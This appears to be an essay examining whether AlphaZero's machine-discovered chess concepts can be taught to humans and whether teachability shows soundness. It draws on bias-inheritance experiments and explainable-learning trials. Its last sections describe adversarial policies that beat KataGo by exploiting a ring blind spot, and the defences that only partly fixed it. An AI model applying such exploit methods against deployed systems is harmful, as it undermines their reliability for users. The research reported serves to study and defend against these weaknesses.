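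On g5 the bishop attacks a knight, and Black can drive the bishop away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as if White had gone to e3 at once, with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6 rather than h7.

What difference can one square make? AlphaZero's line continues as follows:

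- Black castles, which puts the king behind the pawns on that side.
- White's knight takes a knight on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. The queen now stands in the middle of the board.
- Black's other knight jumps to g4, uncovering an attack by a bishop on the queen.
- White ignores the threat and takes the knight with the h-pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

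White has given up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, plus the pawn on d4. White has no immediate checkmate and goes on developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the final position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* compares the same two positions and also finds that White has the advantage in one and Black in the other.

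The blog post also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop's detour. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and then advance the f-pawn, with a good position. That advance is weaker with the pawn on h6. A player could therefore choose the move to g5 without seeing the queen sacrifice, and the answer would still count as correct.

In another Phase 1 puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster missed a quiet queen move to d2. Schut and colleagues follow AlphaZero's plan for eleven more moves after it. White's king is on b1. Black brings both rooks to the h-file, while White advances pawns on that side and puts a rook on h3. On move 26, White pushes the b-pawn to b4, giving up a pawn that shelters its king. Black's queen takes it with check, and White's king moves into the corner. White offers a second pawn, puts the queen on the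 newly opened b-file, and sacrifices a knight on d5. The rook that went to h3 eight moves earlier then moves across to a3 and attacks Black's queen. The queen retreats, White's bishop captures on a6, and White is better.

After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained the queen's move to d2 well. It stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects the pawn on f4, and puts the queen on a better square in case White later plays b4. The player called the push of the b-pawn "not natural". Other comments on the puzzles included "clever" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These comments show that the players could follow AlphaZero's plans after seeing them, but not that they could find new ones themselves.

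It is also hard to say what the two positions have in common. In one, White wastes a move to provoke a pawn move and then gives up the queen. In the other, White dismantles its own king's shelter. Schut and colleagues say the concept exploits tactical weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving piece placement. They concede that the link between the examples may not be immediately clear, and their description would fit much good chess. They also compared the concept's vector with those of concepts that people had already labelled, and found positive links to "space" for White and to "recapture", perhaps because these plans give up material and win some of it back later.

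The rise from 0/4 to 2/4 is therefore only weak evidence that the lesson helped. If the player would have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles even without it, both would fall in the last four in 6 of the 28 possible arrangements, or 21% of the time.

### What else could have raised the scores?

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that only a larger study could support statistical conclusions. They also mention that puzzles vary in difficulty and that a player may overthink. Their most interesting caution is that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept.

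A player might narrow a position down to a natural move and a strange one. In Phase 1 she trusts her training and plays the natural move. In Phase 2 she sees that AlphaZero preferred the strange move in most of the twelve puzzles. When she faces a similar choice in Phase 3, she picks the strange move, and her score goes up. She has learned that AlphaZero usually prefers the strange move in this puzzle collection, but that lesson would apply equally well to every concept in it.

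Schut and colleagues reply that priming should affect grandmasters less than weaker players, because grandmasters already search routinely for non-obvious ideas. This is a fair point about which moves they consider, but it is less convincing about which moves they choose, because a player may find an odd move quickly and still not trust it. Such a player could get the next puzzle right by trusting moves that look wrong a little more, without learning a new concept.

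*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives a different reason to doubt that the players learned the concepts. It suggests that strong players often know an idea and spot it in the position, but reject the move because they miss a critical reply several moves later or weigh two good ideas wrongly. The bishop's detour to g5 fits this explanation fairly well. Every grandmaster knows about provoking a pawn weakness, but the hard part is seeing that, three moves after the bishop's retreat, White can safely leave the queen where it is.

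If the blogger is right, the grandmasters failed in Phase 1 because AlphaZero calculates better, not because they lacked a concept. But this explains the low baseline better than it explains the improvement. Looking through a dozen solutions doesn't make anyone much better at calculating, especially a world champion. If the grandmasters learned no concepts, something else must explain the rise from 25% to 47%, most obviously luck or priming.

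### The missing control group

A control group could have separated these explanations. When Schut and colleagues taught a student network, they trained the same network on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, though several would have been useful.

One group could solve both sets of puzzles without seeing solutions in between, which would measure the effect of practice. A second group could study AlphaZero's lines in positions unrelated to the concepts. If the second group improved as much as the players who saw the prototypes, priming would be enough to explain the gain.

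A study could use fewer players by making each grandmaster her own control. She would answer Phase 1 puzzles for concepts A and B but see solutions only for A, and then answer new puzzles for both. Priming should improve her results on both concepts, while learning A should mainly improve her results on A. A second player would see the solutions for B instead, in case one concept was easier.

If the control group in a controlled study stayed at 25% and the taught group reached 47%, each group would have to answer about 75 puzzles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 12 puzzles per player, that means six or seven players in each group. If priming alone lifted the control group to 36%, half of the observed gain, each group would need roughly 300 puzzles, or 25 players. The real numbers would be higher, because these figures treat the puzzles as independent. It would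 be very hard to recruit 50 players of world-title strength, and weaker players might be unable to learn the same concepts or, as Schut and colleagues suggest, might need a different kind of teaching. A design in which each player is her own control is therefore much more attractive.

### Later work

No other group seems to have repeated the experiment with human players, and later work mostly addresses it indirectly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the analysis of AlphaZero's concepts used only standard chess positions. It studies a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without an explicit search. The transformer has a rating of about 2750 in standard chess, which is strong grandmaster level, but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces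 behind the pawns.

The contrast is a warning about networks. It doesn't show that AlphaZero or its human pupils would fail in the same way, but it suggests a harder test for the pupils. The puzzles in Phase 3 came from the same pool as those in Phase 1, so a player could do better by recognising a familiar arrangement of pieces. If a player had learned something more general, such as when to give up a queen for a small weakness near the king, the lesson should still help when the pieces started in unfamiliar places.

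Outside chess, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compares people who learn from a machine with groups made up only of people. The grandmaster study lacks this kind of comparison. The paper also explains that before a machine's discovery can change how a population behaves, people must be able to recognise that the new strategy is better, learn it, and pass it on to others.

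The grandmasters faced only the middle one of these tasks. They received AlphaZero's lines as the solutions, so they did not have to judge whether those moves were better than their own. Schut and colleagues report no later test of what the players remembered and no attempt by the players to teach others.

Schut and colleagues would like future pupils to question AlphaZero. A player could try her own move against it and see how it replies. The grandmaster who wanted to put the bishop on e3 immediately could have played the whole line with Black's pawn on h7 and seen the queen sacrifice fail.

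## Why would successful teaching show that a concept is a real reason?

Suppose that a larger study with proper controls repeated the grandmaster experiment, and the players again did better on new puzzles. Luck and priming would no longer explain the gain. Would it follow that the concepts are sound reasons for moves? The argument that it would has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who study examples of the concept do better on new examples of it.
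2. If the concept were an artifact that fitted only the positions it came from, studying those positions would not help with others.
3. A human learner has neither the network's weights nor its training, so a quirk of the network has no obvious way into the learner's play.
4. Strong players check ideas by analysis. They look for the opponent's best reply, and they tend to drop an idea that fails against it.
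5. Therefore the best explanation of the improvement is a real regularity of good play, which the machine found and the learner picked up.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if some other explanation fits the improvement equally well.

The second premise is solid, and it already applied when a student network learned from some prototypes and improved on others. Human pupils add the third. The student network was an earlier version of its teacher, so its agreement with the teacher is weaker evidence than an independent learner's would be. A grandmaster is more independent, though not completely. Schut and colleagues note that chess engines play a key role in how players prepare, and that researchers have already asked whether people are adopting AlphaZero's ideas.

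The fourth premise supports soundness the most, although it has the least to do with learning. If a grandmaster analyses a queen sacrifice and finds that White is better in every line, that is evidence for the move, even if she never solves another puzzle. Success on later puzzles would be evidence that the idea applies more widely. But her analysis counts as a check only if she is free to conclude that the machine is wrong. The players in the experiment received AlphaZero's lines as the solutions, so a player who couldn't make a line work had good reason to blame her own calculation.

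Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the concept is sound. To conclude that AlphaZero chose its moves *because* of the concept, we would need a further premise about how the program works internally.

### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

People proposed testing a machine's knowledge on human pupils long before AlphaZero. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises three grades of learning program that Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, distinguished in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who studied only the data.

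*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes Michie's account of some International Masters, players one title below grandmaster, who tried to win with a queen against a machine defending with a rook. The machine played perfectly, taking its moves from a gigantic look-up table, but the moves came without any explanation. Its defence, which included separating the king from the rook, seemed so bizarre to the masters that it left them "grasping air". They lacked a lesson that would have made sense of the moves.

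Later researchers turned the criterion into a subtraction. In the version that Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, use, the effect of an explanation is

E = C_ex − C

Here C is people's average accuracy on new cases after they briefly study some examples. C_ex is the average accuracy of comparable people who also study an explanation based on what the machine learned from those examples. The explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if E is negative.

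The grandmaster study had no control group, so it did not measure C. It is also less clear what "the data alone" would be in chess, since the grandmasters saw only examples, not rules. The natural counterpart is a set of AlphaZero's lines that the concept vector did not select. A player who studies those sees the machine's moves but not the grouping that the concept is supposed to provide.

### The grandparent relation in disguise

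*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues (2018) with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The pupils were 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück who knew logic and some programming. The teacher was Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples.

The researchers disguised the relation "grandparent of" as chemistry. They replaced the members of a family tree with invented substances and the word "grandparent" with "exothermic". A grandparent is a parent of a parent, so the hidden concept was a chain of two parent relations. Metagol learned the correct rules from a few positive and negative examples.

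One group of 22 students saw the same examples. Thirteen tried to state the rule themselves, and one succeeded. The whole group then answered seven questions about new cases, read Metagol's rules, and answered seven more. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, read Metagol's rules, and answered only the second set of questions.

The first group, leaving out the student who had found the rule, averaged 1.76 correct answers before reading the rules and 5.24 afterwards. The group that read the rules straight away averaged 4.33. These students had had no practice on the test, so practice can't explain their lead of 2.57 over the unaided students. That lead is about 3.7 standard errors, based on the published standard deviations. Including the student who found the rule would raise the unaided average only to 2.0.

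Some of the gain may come from students being more willing to answer. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two given substances, so a student who guessed at all five would get 2.5 right on average. The unaided students did worse than that, presumably because many of them declined to guess. But both groups ended up well above the guessing level, so the rules must have taught them something.

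The trial differs from the grandmaster study in two ways. The students received the lesson as a written rule and had to apply it, while the grandmasters had to find the lesson themselves. The researchers had also fixed the right answers before Metagol learned anything, so if Metagol had learned a wrong rule, students who applied it would have lost marks.

### When correct lessons don't help

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues moved from family trees to noughts and crosses, which they disguised as a contest for territory on three islands because nearly everyone can play the original. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island, or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose moves in rotated and reflected versions of the original 15. During training, both groups saw which moves were right, and one group also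 saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

One of these rules is, in effect, that you win if you can make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Your opponent can fill only one of the two empty squares, so you complete the other line. This is a sound reason for the move, and the game is small enough to confirm it by checking every continuation.

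The explanations sometimes produced significantly better play than self-study and sometimes significantly worse. Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A set of rules does harm if it is too large for people to search through and take in. It doesn't help if applying it takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem directly. The harmful explanations came from a winning strategy, so a lesson can lower people's scores without being false. Failing to teach a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is unsound.

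The order of lessons also matters. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects using a balance scale. Those who learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort did better at sorting than those who learned sorting first, and some of them rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. So the same concept could pass or fail a teachability test depending on what the pupil had studied before it.

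The most recent of these trials found no overall benefit from explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would rule out the most possibilities. Of the 144 participants they analysed, 40 learned on their own, 62 read explanations that language models had written from rules a program had learned, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related kinds of problem. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had started well gained from the experts' explanations on the circuit problems, but not from the language models'.

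Three language models, including the two that wrote the explanations used in the trial, had rated machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates of earlier studies. But the higher ratings did not lead to learning. This became clear only when human pupils were scored on how much information their chosen tests would yield.

### Agreement is not success

In all these trials, the right answers are determined independently of the machine, by the definition of a grandparent, the rules of a game, the order of weights on a scale, or the wiring of a circuit. The grandmasters' answers, however, counted as right if they matched AlphaZero's.

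Schut and colleagues define a concept as knowledge that is useful because it helps someone solve a task. But the task they set is to find AlphaZero's move, so improvement shows that people have become better at predicting AlphaZero. As with the student network, the score doesn't distinguish good patterns from bad ones. A player who learns to recognise positions in which AlphaZero looks further ahead than any human becomes better at chess, and might go from solving one puzzle in four to solving two. A player who picks up one of AlphaZero's mistaken habits might make the same gain while becoming worse at chess.

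AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its moves are nearly always good, which gives us a reason to trust them even before anyone has taught them. But this reason applies to AlphaZero's play as a whole, and the puzzles are an unusual sample of it, because a search for moves that no human would play also tends to select mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that out of every 100 moves AlphaZero plays, 90 are good and familiar, 8 are good and new to humans, and 2 are mistakes. Its error rate is 2%. If we discard the familiar moves, 10 are left and 2 of them are mistakes, so the error rate rises to 20%.

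Some of the moves in the study have another kind of support. The queen sacrifice has concrete lines that anyone can check, and the position can be compared with the one in which the sacrifice fails. But then the lines are the evidence that the move is good, and the grandmaster's later score adds little.

Predicting the machine can still be worthwhile. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) separate two goals, doing well at a task and having an accurate mental model of the machine. They value an accurate mental model for its own sake, as a way for people to keep up with increasingly capable systems. An agreement score is a reasonable measure of that accuracy. For the goal of doing well, they recommend measuring performance on the task itself, because knowledge beyond any human's is hard to validate directly.

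### Tumours, fat and survival

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because they thought a concept's usefulness was easier to check in chess than in fields such as medicine. Yet medicine is where researchers have compared a machine's concept with an outcome that the machine does not define.

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn et al., 2021) describes a neural network that uses microscope slides of tumour tissue to predict how long patients with bowel cancer will survive. To find out what the predictions depended on, the researchers grouped the tissue into visually similar clusters. The cluster with the highest risk score showed tumour cells next to fat, which became known as the tumour-adipose feature. This feature helped predict survival even after the researchers accounted for other known factors.

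According to *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, later work validated the feature as a predictor of survival that pathologists can learn to recognise and score. A pathologist may mark the feature exactly where the network would, but the test is whether the patients whose slides she marks die sooner. If the network had been wrong to link the feature to survival, even a well-taught pathologist would have learned a useless skill, and the survival records would have shown this.

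Other pathologists had independently described places where tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue in between, and had linked this contact to poor survival. *Converging deep learning* finds striking similarities between their observation and the network's feature. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis, reports substantial overlap, and adds that widespread contact, as the network's feature defines it, carried a higher risk than contact in a few spots. Their observation supports the third premise better than any pupil could, because these pathologists had never seen the network's feature and could hardly have inherited a quirk from it.

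Some of the follow-up work still measures only agreement with a machine. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* covers more than 4,000 patients in four groups and finds that tumours touching fat are more common among those whom a network rated as high-risk. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* uses an independent outcome, the spread of cancer to the lymph nodes, and finds that machine-learned features predicted it in patients from outside the original data. It does not test whether anyone can learn those features.

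The survival studies are retrospective. They used patients whose outcomes were already known, so the network could not have influenced those outcomes, but differences in treatment might have. It is also unclear why the feature predicts survival. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* mentions obesity, a harmful role for the fat cells themselves, and an association with tumours that grow irregularly at their edges as possible explanations. Which one is right hardly matters for a prognosis, but a reason for a chess move must explain what the move achieves. If rooks on open files merely tended to belong to players who were already winning, "the file is open" would predict victory without being a reason to move the rook there.

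### The missing experiment

A chess study could combine Michie's comparison with an independent outcome. It would have three groups:

- The concept group studies AlphaZero's lines in prototypes of one concept.
- The strong-moves group studies the same number of AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions, which are just as surprising and just as clearly better than the alternatives.
- The sham group studies lines from an engine that the researchers have deliberately spoiled, for instance by making it overrate pawns at the edge of the board. These examples share a pattern too, but the moves are bad.

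The researchers randomly assign players to groups and don't tell them which group they are in until the end. Everyone then solves the same new puzzles, some based on the real concept and some on the sham. Each answer gets two marks, one for matching the relevant machine's move and one for being a good move.

An endgame tablebase is the best way to check whether a move is good. Each puzzle should have only one move that keeps the win or the draw, since otherwise a player could score by accident. Any positions that AlphaZero gets wrong are especially valuable, because a player who has learned a sound principle may find the right move there, while one who has learned to imitate AlphaZero will repeat its mistake. But most of the concepts the grandmasters studied probably involve too many pieces for a tablebase.

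For positions with more pieces, the researchers would need a different engine. Lc0, an open-source program that Schut and colleagues describe as a reimplementation of AlphaZero, would be a poor choice because it may share AlphaZero's errors. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero defeated has a different design, but it might mark a discovery as a mistake. A later, much stronger engine of a different design would be better, if given plenty of time for each position.

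Comparing game results avoids relying on any engine's evaluation, but the results are noisy. A strong program could play both sides from the position after AlphaZero's move and from the position after the move the player preferred. If results vary by about 0.4 points per game, reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 points takes roughly 1,000 games from each position, which is easy for computers but infeasible for grandmasters.

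This last test needs no pupils, and researchers should use it to check that AlphaZero's moves are good before teaching them to anyone. They need pupils to test whether the lesson people take from those moves leads them to good moves in other positions. For that purpose, the puzzles should include pairs of positions that differ in one detail on which the idea depends. The queen sacrifice, for instance, works with Black's pawn on h6 but fails with it on h7. A pupil who has merely become more adventurous will give up the queen in both positions.

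### How much should each result change our minds?

Suppose a concept may be sound, a bad habit (a real pattern in AlphaZero's play that leads to poor moves), or noise with no pattern behind it. We start out 50% confident that it is sound, 20% that it is a bad habit and 30% that it is noise. The table shows how likely each result might be in each case, and how confident we should be that the concept is sound after seeing that result. Except for the first row, the likelihoods are guesses, chosen to show how the reasoning works.

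| Result | If sound | If a bad habit | If noise | Confidence that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player's score rises, with no control group | 62% | 62% | 35% | 58% |
| Concept group agrees with AlphaZero more than the strong-moves group does | 60% | 60% | 8% | 68% |
| It agrees more *and* finds better moves | 50% | 5% | 3% | 93% |
| It agrees more but does *not* find better moves | 10% | 55% | 5% | 29% |
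| It does not agree more | 40% | 40% | 92% | 36% |

The first row shows the grandmaster study's evidence for one concept. A player's score rises about 35% of the time by luck alone, and about 62% of the time if the lesson lifts the player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 47%, as in the pooled results. One such rise should therefore increase our confidence that the concept is a real reason from 50% to only 58%, or less if priming also raises scores.

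The second row adds a control group but still scores by agreement. Its last figure comes from multiplying each starting probability by the likelihood next to it, which gives 0.30 for a sound concept, 0.12 for a bad habit and 0.024 for noise. The sound concept's share of the total is 68%. All of the increase in its probability comes from noise becoming less likely. A sound concept is still two and a half times as probable as a bad habit, just as it was before the experiment.

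Only an independent judge changes that ratio. If the concept group also finds better moves, the ratio of soundness to bad habit rises by a factor of ten. If the group agrees more with AlphaZero without finding better moves, the ratio falls by a factor of five and a half, so a result that looked like a success in the second row now counts against the concept. Someone with other starting beliefs would get different percentages but the same factors.

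The sham group tests the fourth premise, that strong players reject bad ideas when they analyse them. The table assumes that players learn a bad habit as easily as a sound concept. If the sham group resisted the bad habit, so that teaching it improved agreement only 15% of the time instead of 60%, the figure in the second row would rise from 68% to 85%. Agreement with AlphaZero would then be fairly good evidence that a concept is sound, even without a tablebase.

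## Can people learn and apply a machine's bad reason?

The argument that a teachable concept is sound depends on learners rejecting bad ideas. One way to test whether they do is to teach them something false that they are able to recognise as false.

### Errors that outlast the machine

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of "tissue samples", which were grids of 2,500 dark and light cells, and judged whether the patient was ill. Half learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and half learned the reverse. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who twice got fewer than five of six samples right. The remaining participants therefore had a sound reason for the right answers before any machine was involved.

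Some participants then classified samples with the help of a fictitious AI system, which displayed "positive" or "negative" above each picture. In the first two experiments, the system labeled 50 of the 60 samples correctly. It always mislabeled the other ten, which all had 40% dark and 60% light cells. Among the 169 students in the first experiment, those with the system's help got an average of 2.2 of these ten wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

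That only shows that people follow bad advice while they are getting it. The second experiment, with 199 new participants, added 25 samples that everyone classified alone. People who had previously had help got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, down from 35% with the system switched on, but people who had never had help got only 5% wrong. In the third experiment, with 197 participants, the error rate barely fell, from 37% with help to 33% afterwards, whereas people who started out working alone got 7% wrong. Mistakes on the other types of sample were rare throughout.

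Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors persisted because people who have relied on a machine may need time to start looking carefully again, or because they may have learned a new criterion from its labels. The second explanation fits the results better. The unaided phases included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither the rule nor the system had supplied an answer. In the third experiment, people who had already worked with the system gave 74% of these samples the label that it had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, against 53% in the other group. A small shift in the cutoff would explain both these answers and the persistent errors. Someone who had learned that dark means ill might now be calling a sample positive unless the light cells clearly outnumbered the dark ones. Nobody stated that rule, but people could have learned it from the examples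 and applied it to new ones, as the grandmasters were supposed to do with AlphaZero's concepts.

This would count as successful teaching if it were scored by agreement with the system, as Schut and colleagues scored the grandmasters. On the 40/60 samples, an answer is wrong exactly when it agrees with the system. In the third experiment, agreement without help was therefore 26 percentage points higher among people who had worked with the system than among those who had not, compared with a gain of 22 points for the grandmasters.

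The comparison has limits. The participants were choosing between two labels in an invented task, with nothing at stake, and had learned the correct rule only minutes earlier. A grandmaster has thousands of hours of chess with which to resist a bad idea. But the participants weren't incompetent, since people working alone classified about 95% of even the difficult samples correctly. Many also knew that the system made mistakes: 58% of those who had its help in the second experiment said so afterwards, and 81% of all participants in the third. (The people who noticed may not be the ones who went on making the errors.)

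Later work suggests that a warning helps only partly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments with the same task. In the second, half of the 198 participants saw a short message saying that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Once the system was off, warned participants got 13% of the critical samples wrong if its errors had been missed cases and 14% if they had been false alarms, compared with 24% and 31% for participants who weren't warned. The message had no significant effect on responses to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so it may have made people more careful without removing the criterion they had picked up. In the last experiment, people who had the warning and the system's help still made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout.

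The effect does not seem to be limited to coloured cells. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, across a range of tasks and algorithms. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The researchers in that study believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria.

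### A good rule, half learned

People can also learn something false from a machine's true lesson. In the trial that disguised noughts and crosses as a contest for islands, Ai and colleagues recruited 90 adults online and analysed the 58 with middling initial scores, 29 who saw explanations and 29 who didn't. The explanations helped with positions winnable in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no clear difference on those winnable in one. On positions winnable in three moves, the scores of people who had seen the explanations fell (p = 0.005).

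The rule for winning in three is correct but long. You make a move that gives you exactly one pair and leaves you able to win in two after your opponent blocks it. Suppose X has the top-left corner, O has the top-middle square, and X is to move. If X takes the bottom-left corner, O has to block in the middle-left square. X then takes the centre, which makes two pairs at once, and wins. X can also make a pair by taking the bottom-right corner. But O then blocks in the centre, which gives O a pair in the middle column, and with correct play the game is a draw. Someone who remembers only "make a pair" can't tell which of the two corners to take.

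Ai and colleagues explain the fall in much this way: people learned part of the rule. To estimate how much a learner can take in, they count the possible rules of a given length. Each clause of a rule follows one of m templates with at most j conditions, and each of its j + 1 slots holds one of p basic ideas, such as "move" or "number of pairs". The number of possible rules with n clauses is then

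mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

In the island game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each clause can take 32 forms. People's written accounts of their strategies suggested that the online participants could manage about two clauses, and a group of university students about four. There are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses and about a million with four. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses, and there are about 34 billion possible rules of that length.

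People don't search through billions of rules, and Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from the same trial whose results they wanted to explain, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The written answers are better evidence. None of the 86 answers about three-move positions gave a good account of the strategy. Ai and colleagues also ran the learning program Metagol on one participant's move to see what rule it implied. Metagol produced a rule for stopping the opponent from taking an island, in a position where the participant could have won at once.

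The evidence for harm is still weak, because the groups were small and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect in either direction. But the grandmasters could also have learned only part of an idea. A player could remember the queen sacrifice but forget the condition on Black's h-pawn. On puzzles where the sacrifice works, this would raise her agreement with AlphaZero as much as remembering the whole idea would.

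### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A program can be far stronger than any human overall and still be badly wrong about one kind of position. So AlphaZero's superhuman play doesn't by itself make a machine with built-in errors an unfair stand-in for it.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and chooses its moves by tree search, much as AlphaZero does. They found that KataGo's network rates certain large groups that form a closed ring as safe even when the opponent is on the way to capturing them. In games that KataGo lost this way, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before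 the capture.

To find the flaw, Wang and colleagues trained another program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo did better with more search, but it still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the attacking program loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges.

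The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion, KataGo's author reports that the misjudgement goes away in many positions if one edits the board to break the ring, even if the other tactical features stay the same. A commenter in *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network may have learned to judge groups by passing simple information about nearby empty points from stone to stone, a method that would work in more than 99.9% of cases. Around a closed ring, presumably, the information can return to where it started and be counted twice. The commenter was more than 70% confident in something like this explanation, and blamed a combination of scarce examples and KataGo's use of convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

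The type of network is probably not the main cause. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a strong Go program that used a transformer, a different kind of network that can relate distant points directly, and it had the same weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to find errors that both sides share.

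If somebody had extracted "a large ring is safe" from KataGo as a concept in 2021, the prototypes would have been positions in which KataGo leaves a threatened ring alone and plays elsewhere. A student who studied them could have learned to do the same, matched KataGo's moves in new positions, and scored very well on a test of teachability. She would have learned a real regularity in a superhuman program's play, but she would have lost groups by following it.

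Such positions are rare in self-play, so a method that takes its positions from the program's own games might miss this error. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their results don't show that AlphaZero has a comparable flaw in chess. They mention a separate attack on a replica of AlphaZero at Go, which won 65% of its games when the replica ran 800 simulations per move, the number AlphaZero used in training.

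### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacking program soon became nearly ineffective, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move. But after further training, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions and tried two defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other defence was the transformer. The table gives the attackers' results in games where the defending program used 65,536 visits per move.

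| Defending network | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues. Each row involves a different attacker, so the rise between December and May doesn't mean KataGo got worse. None of these networks is newer than May 2024, and later ones may do better.

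The defences made attacks harder. A fresh attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round network at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the training seems to have taught the networks about particular rings rather than rings in general. Tseng and colleagues note that the variations that defeated the defended networks look minor to humans, who find them all about equally easy to handle. The networks failed to learn the sound version of this concept from many examples, though a novice can learn it from a short explanation.

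### What would testing in play have caught?

The best defence of the argument is that none of these learners faced consequences for using a bad reason. A chess player who picks up a bad idea will try it against strong opponents and lose, or will analyse it at home and find the refutation. Grandmasters constantly test ideas in both ways, so they should soon discard a bad one.

This is a good reply to the experiments on diagnosis. Anybody who compared the number of dark and light cells could have caught the system's error, and a score after each answer would probably have corrected most people quickly. Vicente and Matute describe no such feedback in the main task. Their results therefore show that people can learn a bad criterion when they get no feedback on their answers. The grandmasters also lacked feedback during the study, since no opponent replied to their moves.

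Play would also expose a half-learned rule in noughts and crosses, at least against an opponent who blocks properly. Ai and colleagues could see the harm because they scored moves against perfect play. But the pupil might blame the machine's rule for her losses and give it up, even though the rule is correct and she lost because she had learned only part of it. She can infer from a loss that something in her thinking was wrong, but she would need to go back over the game to find out what.

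The misjudged rings are much harder for the defender. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness before their attack. Strong opponents didn't expose it, probably because they have little reason to aim for such positions. The plan is poor against a competent human, as the attacking program's losses to amateurs show.

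A student who had learned that large rings are safe could have tested the idea against KataGo, but KataGo would presumably not have attacked her rings, because it misjudged them too. Other engines would not have been a reliable check either, because people have used the same plan to beat several other strong programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Researchers who judged moves by having one strong program play both sides would have the same problem, since neither side would exploit the error.

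Success against a strong opponent can also mislead. A Go expert who helped develop the attack studied the attacking program's games and learned to carry out its plan without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Most of the plan's value depended on the bot's error, even though results against a superhuman opponent made it look like a superb way to play Go.

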